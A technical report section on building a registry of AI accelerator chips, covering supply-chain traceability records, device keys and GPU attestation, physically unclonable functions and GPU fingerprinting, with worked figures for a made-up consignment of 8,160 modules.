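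*Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) is the second draft of NIST's general framework for tracing manufactured goods. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, objected to much of it. The draft assumed that a chip's manufacturer also sells it, which is wrong for Nvidia and every other company that designs chips but outsources manufacturing. It also left out contract manufacturers and distributors. The association worried more about confidentiality, because a customer may also be a competitor, and anyone able to run bulk searches could map a company's sales volumes, suppliers and customers. It wanted a voluntary system that stored only links, while each owner kept its own data.

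The final version, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, published in September 2026, largely fits that wish. Each company turns its internal data into standard event records and links them cryptographically to earlier records, so that nobody can change an old record without detection. There is no central store, and a company can disclose some facts and withhold others. According to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, the example code was still under review when NIST released the framework. It is therefore too early to look for adoption.

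Large buyers may create the pressure for chip traceability that was missing before. At NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* (2026), Google and Microsoft engineers argued that cloud providers have to verify their hardware and can't do it alone, according to *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* by Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026). The cloud companies' group proposed agreeing on a minimum set of data fields within six months and running a trial within a year. But Lightman and colleagues found that few companies wanted to replace their own systems with a universal one, and that there was no agreement on who should pay. NIST planned to start a prototype in mid-2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

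Even if the framework is widely adopted, it won't serve as a chip registry. It is designed for a buyer who has a product and wants to trace its history. An export official instead has a list of chips that left the factory and needs to know who has each one now. Linked records can trace a chip only as far as the last company that chose to add a record, and smugglers won't add one.

### What to import on day one

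For the made-up consignment, the custodian could get a usable list from three companies. Nvidia would supply 8,160 rows, each with the module's serial number, exact model, UUID, per-device identifier, first buyer and shipping date. The server manufacturer would say which eight modules it put in each of the 1,000 servers. The cloud company would then run Nvidia's tool on every server, return 8,000 pairs of serial numbers and UUIDs, and scan the labels on the 160 spares. The custodian would have to account for any number that appeared in one list but not the others before accepting the entry.

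The pairing of serial number and UUID matters most, because only the serial number is visible on a boxed spare, and two GPUs on one board may share a serial number. The registry also needs an identifier for the package itself, so Nvidia would have to state which of its numbers stay with a package when a repair workshop moves it to another module.

Manufacturers can keep the records of wafer lots and die positions, since these would hardly help anyone find a missing server and companies guard them closely. The registry's custodian needs only the right to request them during an investigation, perhaps through a stored link of the kind the industry association favours.

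These records could still help establish how many chips exist. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a post by nacicankaya, infers from normal industry practice that TSMC keeps the fused ID of every die it has made. It proposes that TSMC hash the IDs in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one short hash remains, and publish only that. Nobody could then alter or delete an ID without changing the final hash, and outsiders would learn nothing about TSMC's customers. This would cost almost nothing and is worth doing early, before anyone has a strong motive to tamper with the records. The hash would not reveal any IDs that TSMC left out before publishing it. The records also count dies, so the custodian would need packaging records to work out the number of packages.

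Registry entries for older accelerators will be less complete. Nvidia can probably list the serial numbers it shipped and the first buyers, but many of those chips have since passed to other holders. The custodian should import these records anyway, with the source of each fact and a status such as "holder not confirmed". An inspector who later finds one of these chips will then at least have the first buyer's name to start from.

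AMD already offers something close to a service for importing chipmakers' records into a registry. A customer scans a barcode or types in a serial number and receives a signed record with the lot, wafer, die position and factory. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* says that coverage starts with "silicon components" and will expand, but it doesn't mention accelerators by name. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarizes a talk in which AMD's Prabhu Jayanna argued that outside auditors should check such records too.

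The signature on AMD's record proves that AMD issued the record for that serial number, but not that the device being inspected is the one with that number. Because serial numbers are easy to copy, finding a device's number on a list is weak evidence of the device's identity.

Imported numbers can still expose some false claims. Suppose the cloud company reports module M-5083 in its own data centre, and a month later an inspector in another country reads the same number from a running server. The registry would flag the duplicate at once, and at least one of the two records must be false or out of date. But the number alone can't show which machine has the real M-5083, and the registry would have no duplicate to flag if it only ever received the false record.

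## Giving each chip a secret key it can prove it holds

Anyone who sees a serial number can repeat it, so a forger who observes one check can pass the next. A device key avoids this because the chip uses it to sign a new random number at each check and never reveals the key itself.

A key stored in the silicon also stays with the package when a repair workshop moves it to another module, while the module's serial number label stays behind. The public key is therefore the best permanent identifier for a registry of packages, and the registry can also record the serial number and UUID for everyday use.

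### From a random secret to a certified key

Nvidia has published little about how its GPUs get their keys. CHIPS Alliance describes the process more fully in *Caliptra*, its specification for an open security block that companies can build into data-centre chips. The design began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs.

The process starts with the device secret, a long random number unique to each chip. The factory burns this number into microscopic fuses like those that hold a chip ID. Software can read a chip ID, but only one small block of hardware can read the device secret. Caliptra also stores the secret in encrypted form. Each time the chip powers up, its hardware decrypts the secret, derives a key from it and erases the working copy.

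That block is part of the chip's root of trust, the circuits and code on which all the chip's other security checks depend. Nothing else in the chip checks the root of trust, so designers keep it small and often fix its code permanently at manufacture. An industry standard, the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), requires that only this engine be able to read the secret and that it block access before other firmware runs. When a debugging mode is on, any attempt to read the secret must fail or return an unrelated value.

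The standard, usually called DICE, then mixes the secret with a hash of the chip's firmware. One of its two formulas is:

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

UDS, the unique device secret, is the number in the fuses. FMC, the first measured code, is the first firmware to run after the root of trust. H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The firmware receives only the result, the compound device identifier (CDI), and can't recover the secret from it. The other formula uses a keyed hash, which protects the secret better.

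Any change to the firmware produces a completely different CDI, so altered firmware can't produce the genuine firmware's keys. But a legitimate update also changes the keys, so a registry that stored a key derived from updatable firmware could no longer match the chip to its record after the next update. Caliptra deals with this by deriving keys in layers, with the chip using each key to sign a certificate for the next one.

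| Key | What goes into it | When it changes | Who or what signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | The device secret | Never | The manufacturer |
| Local identity key | Also random numbers that the owner can burn in | When the owner adds new numbers | The device identity key |
| First firmware key | Also a hash of the first firmware and the chip's security state | When either changes | The local identity key |
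| Runtime firmware key | Also a hash of the main firmware | At each firmware update | The first firmware key |

The registry should store the public half of the device identity key and treat the firmware keys as evidence of the chip's current state. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network processor for servers, similarly separates permanent from temporary certificates. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory puts one certificate into write-protected memory, and the device creates two more each time it starts. These two contain hashes of the firmware and disappear when the power goes off.

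The manufacturer still has to certify the device identity key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the factory steps. A test machine burns the secret into the fuses and asks the chip for a certificate request containing the new public key. It sends the request to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that holds the manufacturer's signing key. The module signs the certificate, and the test machine then moves the chip into its production state, in which debugging needs a signed authorization. Fuses record each state, so the chip can't go back to an earlier one.

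The certificate request needs protection on its way to the signing module. With the first version of Caliptra, an attacker in the supply chain could have replaced a chip's request with their own and received a genuine certificate for a key that no chip held. In the newer process, the chip attaches a code to its request, and the signing module checks the code before signing.

This is also the easiest time to enrol a chip, because the manufacturer has the powered chip, its package number and its public key in one place. For the made-up consignment, Nvidia would add one column to the 8,160 rows it already has to supply. Enrolling the 160 spares later would mean unboxing each one and plugging it in.

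The choice of signature algorithm matters because a chip whose key-deriving code is permanent can't easily switch to a new one. For its network devices, Nvidia (2025) lists an elliptic-curve algorithm that a large enough quantum computer could break. Caliptra's current version adds a second signature designed to resist quantum computers. This signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for the first, or about 38 megabytes for the whole consignment, so storage is no reason to leave it out.

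### Who could hold a copy of the secret

Anyone with a copy of a chip's secret could use an ordinary computer to impersonate that chip. How many people could have a copy depends mostly on where the random number comes from. Caliptra allows three methods.

| Source of the secret | Who could hold a copy | What the registry has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own random-number generator | Nobody, if the chip works as designed | The chip's design and the quality of its generator |
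| Factory equipment, which injects it | The manufacturer, its contractor, or anyone who breaks into the equipment | That nobody kept a copy |
| Both, mixed together | Only someone who has the factory's number and can also learn or predict the chip's | That at least one of the two numbers stayed secret |

The Trusted Computing Group's standard allows injection but notes that the manufacturer or owner may then know the secret. Injection lets a factory rely on one good random-number generator, which it can test more thoroughly than a small one in every chip. Mixing an injected number with one generated on the chip protects against both a weak generator and a leaked factory list, and seems the best choice for a registry.

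Injecting keys at the factory is probably tolerable for export controls. The US government already relies on Nvidia's sales records, and Nvidia has little reason to give its keys to smugglers, so the main worry is theft at a contractor. Under a treaty, though, a rival state could suspect the manufacturer's government of keeping a copy of every key and using the copies to answer challenges on behalf of chips that were somewhere else. Generating keys inside the chip would eliminate the factory's list of them, but the rival would still have to examine the design to be sure that no copy left the chip.

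The best outside account of Nvidia's GPUs describes a key that the factory burns into fuses during manufacture, but doesn't specify whether the chip or the factory generates it. A registry's custodian should ask Nvidia for a written answer and have an auditor check it.

Owners can also reduce their dependence on the factory. In Caliptra, a new owner can burn extra random numbers into the chip on arrival, which gives it a new local identity key. A thief who copied the device secret earlier can't derive this key. The owner then registers the new key and accepts only that one in future. The owner has to register it over a connection nobody can tamper with, or the thief could register a false key first.

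The chip has only two slots for these numbers, so a second-hand buyer may find both used. The method also fails if someone reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance while the chip is away for repair. A registry could still use the method for new chips. The cloud company would add its own numbers on delivery and report the 8,160 new public keys.

### One attestation on an Nvidia GPU

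Nvidia built attestation for confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware hides a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. Attestation lets a customer who rents a GPU check that it is genuine before sending it anything. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the process on an H100 by comparing intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU with Nvidia's patents and open-source code.

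The messages follow SPDM, a standard way for a computer to ask one of its components for certificates and signed measurements. The industry association DMTF publishes SPDM and issued version 1.4 in *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, according to ISO's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to make an attestation key. The permanent device identity key signs a certificate for this new key, as *EnclaveX* (2026) also describes. The check itself then runs as follows:

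1. The verifier, which is the program doing the checking, collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and device identity key. Nvidia's driver software supplies the other three, which lead up through the factory's signing authority and the GPU model to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces this root certificate with its own copy, so that a tampered driver can't substitute a false one.
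2. The verifier checks every signature in the chain and asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number of 32 bytes, and asks for a report. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and firmware, and signs it with the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
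5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference files for that driver and firmware, and compares the measurements with the values in them. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

Intel runs a service that combines checks on its own processors with checks on Nvidia's GPUs. A sample result for Blackwell chips (Intel, 2026) covers two GPUs that responded to the same nonce. For each GPU, it lists the model and a unique 48-digit number. It also reports that the certificate is "valid", that the measurements check was a "success" and that debugging is off.

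One request can cover eight GPUs, so checking the 8,000 installed chips in the consignment would take 1,000 requests. The spares would need a test server, and if it held eight modules at a time, a technician would have to load it 20 times.

The custodian would have to know which registry entry each 48-digit number belongs to. The latest version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything the company's verifier reports, includes this number but not the serial number or the UUID. The oldest version included the UUID. Nvidia should therefore supply the 48-digit number for every chip, along with the public key.

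The custodian would depend on Nvidia in other ways too. Intel's service can run its GPU checks on a local verifier, without sending the reports to Nvidia, but it still needs Nvidia's reference files and revocation service. If the custodian used Nvidia's verification service instead, Nvidia would learn about each check, because it collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity.

A larger obstacle is that most owners don't run their GPUs in confidential mode. Intel's software for collecting the evidence requires that mode, at least in the version written in C, and Gu and colleagues found that a GPU must reset before a mode change takes effect. An inspector might therefore have to interrupt a customer's work to check a chip. Requests sent through the server's management controller, without involving its main operating system, would avoid this. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*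 already describes such requests for its network processors. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, said in a June talk that the company was extending attestation to this route and to its Fleet Intelligence service, which monitors customers' GPUs.

### What a valid answer proves

If nobody has copied the key, a valid answer proves that a particular genuine chip signed the inspector's nonce after the inspector chose it, and that the measured parts of the chip's firmware and settings matched Nvidia's published values. This is much stronger evidence than a serial number. If two machines both reported the serial number M-5083, a valid answer would show which one has the real module, provided that the registry links that module to a device key and the inspector can tell which machine is answering.

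None of the 31 results on Nvidia's current list gives the chip's owner or location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location checks as a separate mechanism that would have to build on a secure identity, and also treats reports on what a chip is computing separately.

A valid answer also doesn't show that the chip is in the server with the matching label. The inspector's nonce reaches the GPU through a computer that the owner controls, and that computer could forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere, which would return a genuine signature. Nertney and Gilson list this among the problems the industry still has to solve, along with the substitution of one component for another.

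There are partial remedies. A time limit on the reply can rule out a very distant chip, which is how some location checks work. Nvidia's list also has an optional field that identifies a GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs. If all eight GPUs in a server report connections to the same switches, they are probably in the same machine. Nvidia has also introduced attestation for its newest switch, the NVLink 6, so an inspector could query the switch as well.

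Confidential computing normally checks the CPU as well as the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that examines signed reports from both processors before the GPU releases its session keys. Intel advises against checking the GPU alone, because a customer's data also passes through the CPU. A registry that only needs to identify which chip answered its question can be less strict, since an untrusted CPU can't forge the GPU's signature. But checking the CPU's software would make it harder for the owner to secretly redirect the question.

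A chip's failure to respond proves very little. The chip may be abroad, but it may also be broken, switched off or in storage. The registry would have to give owners a deadline for explaining why a chip hadn't responded, and send someone to check if the explanation was poor.

### Which accelerators have a key in late 2026

The newest accelerators from the main US suppliers have the necessary hardware, though the suppliers designed it for customers' security, not for governments.

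| Accelerator | Device key and attestation | Limits for a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Volta (V100) | No device attestation of this kind | Checks its own firmware only |
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | Partial, in a trial with Microsoft | Never became a full confidential mode |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Designed for confidential mode |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Designed for confidential mode |
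| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, across the rack | Many parts to check together |
| AMD MI350 series | Yes, based on DICE | Few public details |
| Google Ironwood TPU | Has a root of trust | Google makes and runs the chips |
| Chinese accelerators | Unclear | A US registry could not assume it |

Nvidia has protected the firmware of its data-centre GPUs since the V100. This helps keep altered firmware off the chip but doesn't give an outsider a signed answer from it. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU with full confidential computing. Nvidia later released the same mode for single B200s, and by June 2026 Intel had validated checks on several B200s at once. Nvidia says Vera Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

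AMD's brochure for the MI350 series lists secure boot, which lets only trusted firmware run, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". The attestation feature probably continues in the MI455X, but a custodian would need AMD to confirm that and explain how outsiders can run the check.

Google (2025) says that Ironwood, one of its AI chips (TPUs), has an integrated root of trust. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) adds that it has secure boot and secure debugging. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes Caliptra as the source of a unique ID and attestation for each silicon package, though that passage doesn't mention Ironwood. When Google designs the chip, certifies its key and owns the data centre, the certificate gives an outsider little independent evidence, so inspectors would have to rely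 more on factory records and visits.

It is unclear whether Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, have comparable keys. This matters little for US export controls, which mainly aim to keep American designs out of China. But a treaty registry would also need to cover Chinese chips, and foreign inspectors would want to know who made and certified the keys in them.

Chips without a device key can't get one from a software update. An update could place a key in ordinary memory, but whoever controls the machine could copy it from there. So the V100s and A100s still in use will have to stay in the registry under their serial numbers, with a note that their identity is weaker.

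### When a key gets out

Attackers with physical access have extracted keys from secure processors already in use. The threat models for Caliptra and Nvidia's confidential computing exclude attacks that open the chip package. This exclusion may be reasonable for a cloud customer, whose provider has little to gain from cutting open a GPU. A state that wants to hide thousands of chips has much more to gain, and O'Gara and colleagues conclude that protection may have to withstand such attackers.

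The most useful precaution is to give every chip its own key. If all chips of the same model shared one key, an attacker who stole it could imitate any of them. With separate keys, a cloud company that had secretly sold 360 of its accelerators and wanted to fake all their answers would have to extract 360 keys. The manufacturer could also revoke one compromised chip's certificate without affecting the others.

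A manufacturer can make extracting the key riskier by designing the package so that opening it leaves visible damage (tamper evidence) or destroys the key. Gu and colleagues note that the dense, layered packages of modern GPUs already make such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Inspectors could check a sample of modules for damage, but they would have to remove the heat sink to see most of it.

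The registry can detect possible duplicates by recording the time and source of every valid answer and checking whether the same key was used at two sites on the same day. A serial number reported from two sites might be a typing error, but a device key used at both means that someone has moved the chip very quickly, redirected the registry's question, or copied the key. Any of these warrants a site visit.

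As with serial numbers, a copied key will not appear as a duplicate in the registry if only the copy ever answers. The cloud company could sell a B200 to a buyer who never connects it to a checking service, and keep a device that answers with the B200's key. An inspector would then have to open the server to find that the B200 was gone.

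## Deriving an identity from the silicon's own variations

No two chips are exactly alike, even when they come from the same wafer, because their transistors and wires differ slightly in size and speed. Manufacturers can't control or reproduce these differences. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns them into a number. A chip with a PUF can derive its secret from its own silicon whenever the secret is needed, so the factory doesn't have to burn one into fuses.

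### The first PUFs

The first PUFs were blocks of epoxy mixed with tiny glass spheres, and the materials for each cost about a cent. *Physical One-Way Functions* (Pappu, 2000) described shining a laser through a block, recording the speckle pattern that came out and reducing it to a string of bits. To copy a block, a forger would have to place every sphere to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide changed 46 per cent of the bits. Moving the laser gave a new and essentially unrelated pattern, so a checker could test one block in many different ways.

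Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, showed that ordinary chips could do the same. They loaded an identical design into field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures after buying them. The design had eight loops, each made of 32 buffers and an inverter, in which a signal keeps switching between 0 and 1. Each loop oscillated about 350,000 times in a fixed period of about 21 milliseconds, but the exact count differed from chip to chip. They estimated that ten loops could distinguish up to 10 billion chips. Heat slows all the loops on a chip together, so the researchers compared the ratios between the loops' counts, which change much less than the counts themselves.

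Gassend and colleagues proposed that the manufacturer measure a chip's responses to many challenges before selling it. A challenge is an input that selects which paths the signal takes. To check the chip later, the manufacturer would send one of the recorded challenges, compare the response with the record, and never use that challenge again. This method needs no stored key, but the record has to stay secret, and the chip has to go back for new measurements if the challenges run out. Gassend and colleagues thought the most likely attack was to collect enough responses to build a software model of the chip.

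Most products now keep the PUF's response inside the chip and derive a secret key from it. The chip can then sign a random number sent by the registry, as it would with a fused key, and the registry needs only the matching public key.

### Uniqueness and reliability

Engineers judge a PUF by the Hamming distance between responses, which is the share of bits that differ between two strings of the same length. Uniqueness is the distance between the responses of different chips, and it should be close to 50 per cent, as for two random strings. Reliability depends on the distance between repeated responses from the same chip, which should be close to zero.

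The most common type of PUF in products uses SRAM, the fast memory found in almost every processor. An SRAM cell consists of two inverters that hold each other in one of two states, 0 or 1. When the power comes on, small differences between the cell's transistors push it into one of these states, and most cells settle into the same state every time. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) tested 120,000 cells over 300 start-ups and found that roughly three-quarters never changed. The other cells are nearly balanced, so noise can tip them either way.

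Ring-oscillator PUFs derive from the oscillating loops of 2002. The chip compares two loops of the same design and records a 0 or a 1 depending on which runs faster. Suh and Devadas tested this on 15 FPGAs in 2007, keeping only one comparison in eight to avoid pairs with nearly equal speeds, according to the lecture slides *Physical(ly) Unclonable Functions* (2011). Later work, such as *Novel Randomized Placement for FPGA Based Robust ROPUF with Improved Uniqueness* (2020), improved the results by choosing where on the chip to put the loops.

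Schrijen and van der Leest measured seven types of SRAM at −40, 20 and 80 °C in *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*. The table gives three of them, named by manufacturing generation in nanometres.

| PUF | Chips or memories tested | Average distance between chips | Distance within one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring oscillators, 2007 | 15 | 46.2% | 0.5% on average |
| Ring oscillators, 2020 | Xilinx 7-series FPGAs | up to 49.9% | as low as 0.3% |
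| SRAM, 65 nm | 10 | 50.0% | 3.8% on average at 20 °C, at most 12.2% |
| SRAM, 90 nm (32-bit) | 34 | 49.7% | 2.9% on average at 20 °C, at most 19.6% |
| SRAM, 130 nm (Virage) | 40 | 45.1% | 4.8% on average at 20 °C, at most 20.5% |

Temperature caused most of the SRAM errors, while changing the supply voltage by 10 per cent made almost no difference. All these memories are many generations older than the silicon in a B200. Synopsys, the chip-design company that now sells this kind of SRAM PUF, says the technology works in the smallest current generations.

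Even with the worst memory, two readings of the same chip differ far less than readings of different chips, so a checker could recognize a chip from the raw pattern. Synopsys says that 0.2 kilobytes of SRAM, or about 1,600 cells, is enough for such a rough chip ID. If the cells are independent, the share that differs between unrelated chips will usually be within a few percentage points of 50 per cent, and a chance match among 8,160 packages would be practically impossible. But the raw pattern is only an identifier, like a serial number.

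### From a noisy response to a stable key

Every bit of a cryptographic key has to be correct, so a chip can't use a response with 3 per cent errors as a key. Designers solve this with a fuzzy extractor, a procedure that derives the same key from slightly different readings. At enrolment, the chip takes a first reading and creates helper data, which it uses to correct errors in later readings. The helper data should reveal nothing useful about the key, so designers can store them in ordinary memory or even off the chip.

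The simplest fuzzy extractor uses a repetition code. Suppose five memory cells start up as 10110, and the chip must store a key bit of 1. It writes the key bit five times, as 11111, and compares this with the cells, putting a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data. At a later start-up one cell flips, and the chip reads 10010. Comparing this reading with the helper data in the same way gives 11011. Most of those bits are 1, so the key bit is 1. Someone who sees only the helper data can't tell whether the cells were 10110 with a key bit of 1 or 01001 with a key bit of 0.

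With 15 cells for each key bit, the chip gets the bit wrong only if at least eight cells are wrong. If each cell has a 5 per cent chance of error, independent of the others, the probability of this is:

P = Σ (from i = 8 to 15) C(15, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(15 − i) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷

Here C(15, i) is the number of ways to choose i cells out of 15. The resulting failure rate is about 1.8 in 10 million per bit. A 128-bit key is correct only if every bit is correct, so it fails about 128 times as often, or roughly 2 times in 100,000.

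If the cloud company in the made-up consignment restarted all 8,000 installed chips once a week, about ten times a year a genuine chip would reconstruct the wrong key and fail the registry's check. A technician could usually fix this with another restart, so this failure rate would be tolerable.

Errors aren't independent, and the error rate isn't the same for every chip. A chip that is unusually hot or old has more errors every time it starts. At a 15 per cent error rate, the same code would get about 7.5 per cent of keys wrong. If all 8,000 chips were in that condition, about 600 would fail at each restart, and the registry would have to investigate these false alarms.

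Real designs therefore use stronger codes, often in two layers. Schrijen and van der Leest designed one for an error rate of 21 per cent, slightly higher than any they had measured. An 11-fold repetition code reduces the error rate to about 1.5 per cent, or roughly four wrong bits in a block of 255. A BCH code, a standard type of error-correcting code, can then repair up to 21 wrong bits in each block. The design uses about a kilobyte of SRAM and fails less than once in a billion attempts. *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024) gives an average failure rate below one in a trillion for Synopsys' product. At that rate, weekly restarts of the 8,000 chips would produce one failure every 2.4 million years.

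A fuzzy extractor must also handle memory cells that aren't perfectly random. In one memory type that Schrijen and van der Leest tested, up to 59 per cent of a chip's cells started as 1 at room temperature. Suppose the share is 60 per cent, and an attacker can tell from the helper data that the 15 cells for one key bit contain either ten 1s or five. Ten is about 7.6 times as likely as five, so the attacker can make a good guess at the key bit. To prevent this, the chip collects more secret bits than it needs and hashes them into a shorter key, which cryptographers call privacy amplification. In the worst case, Schrijen and van der Leest could count on only 0.38 secret bits per cell, so their design collects 345 bits to make a 128-bit key.

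### PUF keys and fused keys

| | Fused key | PUF key |
|---|---|---|
| When the power is off | The secret stays in the fuses, sometimes encrypted | The chip holds only helper data |
| Ageing | Blown fuses change little | Errors tend to increase, so the code needs spare capacity |
| Work at the factory | Write the secret and check it | Measure the response, store helper data, and test a sample at several temperatures |
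| Cost | Cheap on the chip, but needs a secure facility if the factory supplies the secret | About a kilobyte of memory and some circuitry, with no secure facility for loading keys |
| Recovery | A new secret needs spare fuses | A backup of the helper data restores the same key |

The main advantage of a PUF is secrecy when the power is off. Semiconductor Engineering notes that someone with physical access can read one-time programmable memory, such as fuses, even when the chip is off. Herder and Devadas (2014) add that properly protecting stored keys requires tamper detection that is always powered. Spare accelerators boxed in a warehouse would lack this protection because they have no power.

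This advantage is smaller against an owner who wants to cheat, because the owner can switch the chip on, and the key then exists briefly inside it. Bijnens and van der Leest report that security laboratories found no weakness in Synopsys' SRAM PUF. But academic researchers have modelled some types of PUF in laboratories and copied others, so a custodian shouldn't take the word "unclonable" literally.

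Either a PUF or a random-number generator on the chip can save the cost of a secure facility, and Caliptra already allows the latter. TechInsights' *PUFs Generate Native Keys to Secure SoCs* describes a hypothetical company that saves money by loading IDs without a secure facility, then finds several devices in use with the same ID and can't tell which is genuine. Either method would prevent this.

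A chip needs its own, unaltered helper data to reconstruct its key. AMD's *Using the PUF* (2025) warns that start-up software containing one board's helper data works only on that board. The custodian should therefore keep a backup of each chip's data. With Schrijen and van der Leest's design, the helper data for all 8,160 packages would take up less than 9 megabytes. A backup won't help if the chip has aged beyond what the error-correcting code can correct. The chip would then have to enrol again with a new key, and the registry should link the new entry to the old one only after an inspector has confirmed that the package is the same.

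A chipmaker could also combine the two methods by using a PUF key to encrypt the secret in the fuses, as Synopsys does in one of its products. Someone who read the fuses would then get only encrypted data, and the manufacturer could keep its existing process for certifying keys.

### Which products use PUFs

PUFs are common in commercial chips. Synopsys' *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* reports that the company's SRAM PUF is in more than 1.5 billion devices, including microcontrollers and smart-card chips. Xilinx, now part of AMD, licensed a PUF from Verayo for its Zynq UltraScale+ chips, according to Fierce Electronics' *Verayo PUF IP on Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Devices Addresses Security Demands*. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC PUF Helper Data* (2022) states that the chip can recreate its key across its full rated temperature range throughout its lifetime.

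Some chips that run AI models have PUFs too. AMD's *Device Identification* (2026) says customers can use the PUF in Versal chips to create a unique identifier. Versal chips combine programmable circuits with small processors called AI Engines, according to AMD's *Introduction to Versal Adaptive SoCs* (2025). The Alveo V80 accelerator card uses a Versal chip, according to Xilinx's *AVED Overview*. PUFsecurity, another supplier, says its technology is in Himax's WiseEye2, a small AI processor for devices. All of these chips are much less powerful than a B200.

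No large data-centre GPU is publicly known to derive its identity from a PUF. Outside accounts of Nvidia's GPUs describe a key burned into fuses. Synopsys lists data-centre chips among the products that use its PUF but doesn't name them, so a custodian would have to ask each manufacturer. The answer would make little difference to the registry, which would store a public key either way.

### Recognizing a GPU by measuring it

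GPUs of the same model differ slightly even without a PUF, and software may be able to measure the differences. Tee and Happel (2026) tried this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* because location checks usually rely on a stored key, which an owner could extract and give to a decoy. A fingerprint measured from the hardware would not require a stored key.

One program identifies a GPU by making its parts race each other. A GPU's cores are divided into groups called streaming multiprocessors, of which an H200 has 132. One thread (a single sequence of instructions) from each group reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The number it reads is how many threads got there first, and this order varies between GPUs. The checker sends a seed, a number that determines which thread runs in each group and how long it waits before joining the race. After many rounds, the program joins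 the results into a fingerprint. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so the GPU's owner can't reuse an old one.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They registered the fingerprints from eight of every ten runs and matched each of the other two to the closest registered fingerprint. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 per cent).

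This is a promising result from a small test. Even if accuracy didn't fall in a larger fleet, the lower end of the interval would mean 120 mistakes among 8,000 chips. Accuracy probably would fall, because 24 GPUs make only 276 pairs that the program could confuse, while the 8,160 in the consignment make about 33 million. Confirming that a GPU is the one its label names is easier, because the program compares its fingerprint with only one registry entry. Identifying an unlabelled GPU in a warehouse would mean searching the whole registry.

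Fingerprints also have to stay the same for years, through changes of temperature and transport between sites. Tee and Happel have not yet tested this. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives some evidence from a different measurement, a map of how long each multiprocessor takes to reach the GPU's memory. On one RTX 5090 gaming card, the map typically varied by only 0.025 per cent during six hours at full load. The map also distinguished this card from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but the two products have different numbers of multiprocessors, so this doesn't show that the map could separate two B200s. The stability test also lasted only six hours, while accelerators stay in service for years.

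Firmware updates could be a bigger problem than ageing. If an update changed the GPU's timing, every fingerprint could shift on the same day, and the custodian would have to enrol the 8,000 installed GPUs again while the cloud company controlled them. The company could then enrol different GPUs in place of ones it had sold. The custodian could require each GPU to sign its new fingerprint with its device key, but the fingerprint would then be no safer than the key. The custodian might do better to measure each update's effect on a few test GPUs and, if the shift were predictable, correct the stored fingerprints.

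The program's 2.9-second running time also makes location checks harder. An owner who made it run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the owner could use that time to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres, allowing for the round trip. Nobody has shown, either, that an owner couldn't simulate a GPU well enough to predict its fingerprints. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a new one could still catch an owner who had defeated the known ones.

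Storing the fingerprints is a weak point too. To check each GPU once a week for five years without repeating a seed, the custodian would need 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, enrolment would take about 1.7 hours per GPU, which a factory could fit into its testing. But the fingerprints would have to stay secret, as the recorded responses did in Gassend and colleagues' scheme, because a thief who got the list could answer for every GPU on it. A registry of public keys could be published without that risk.

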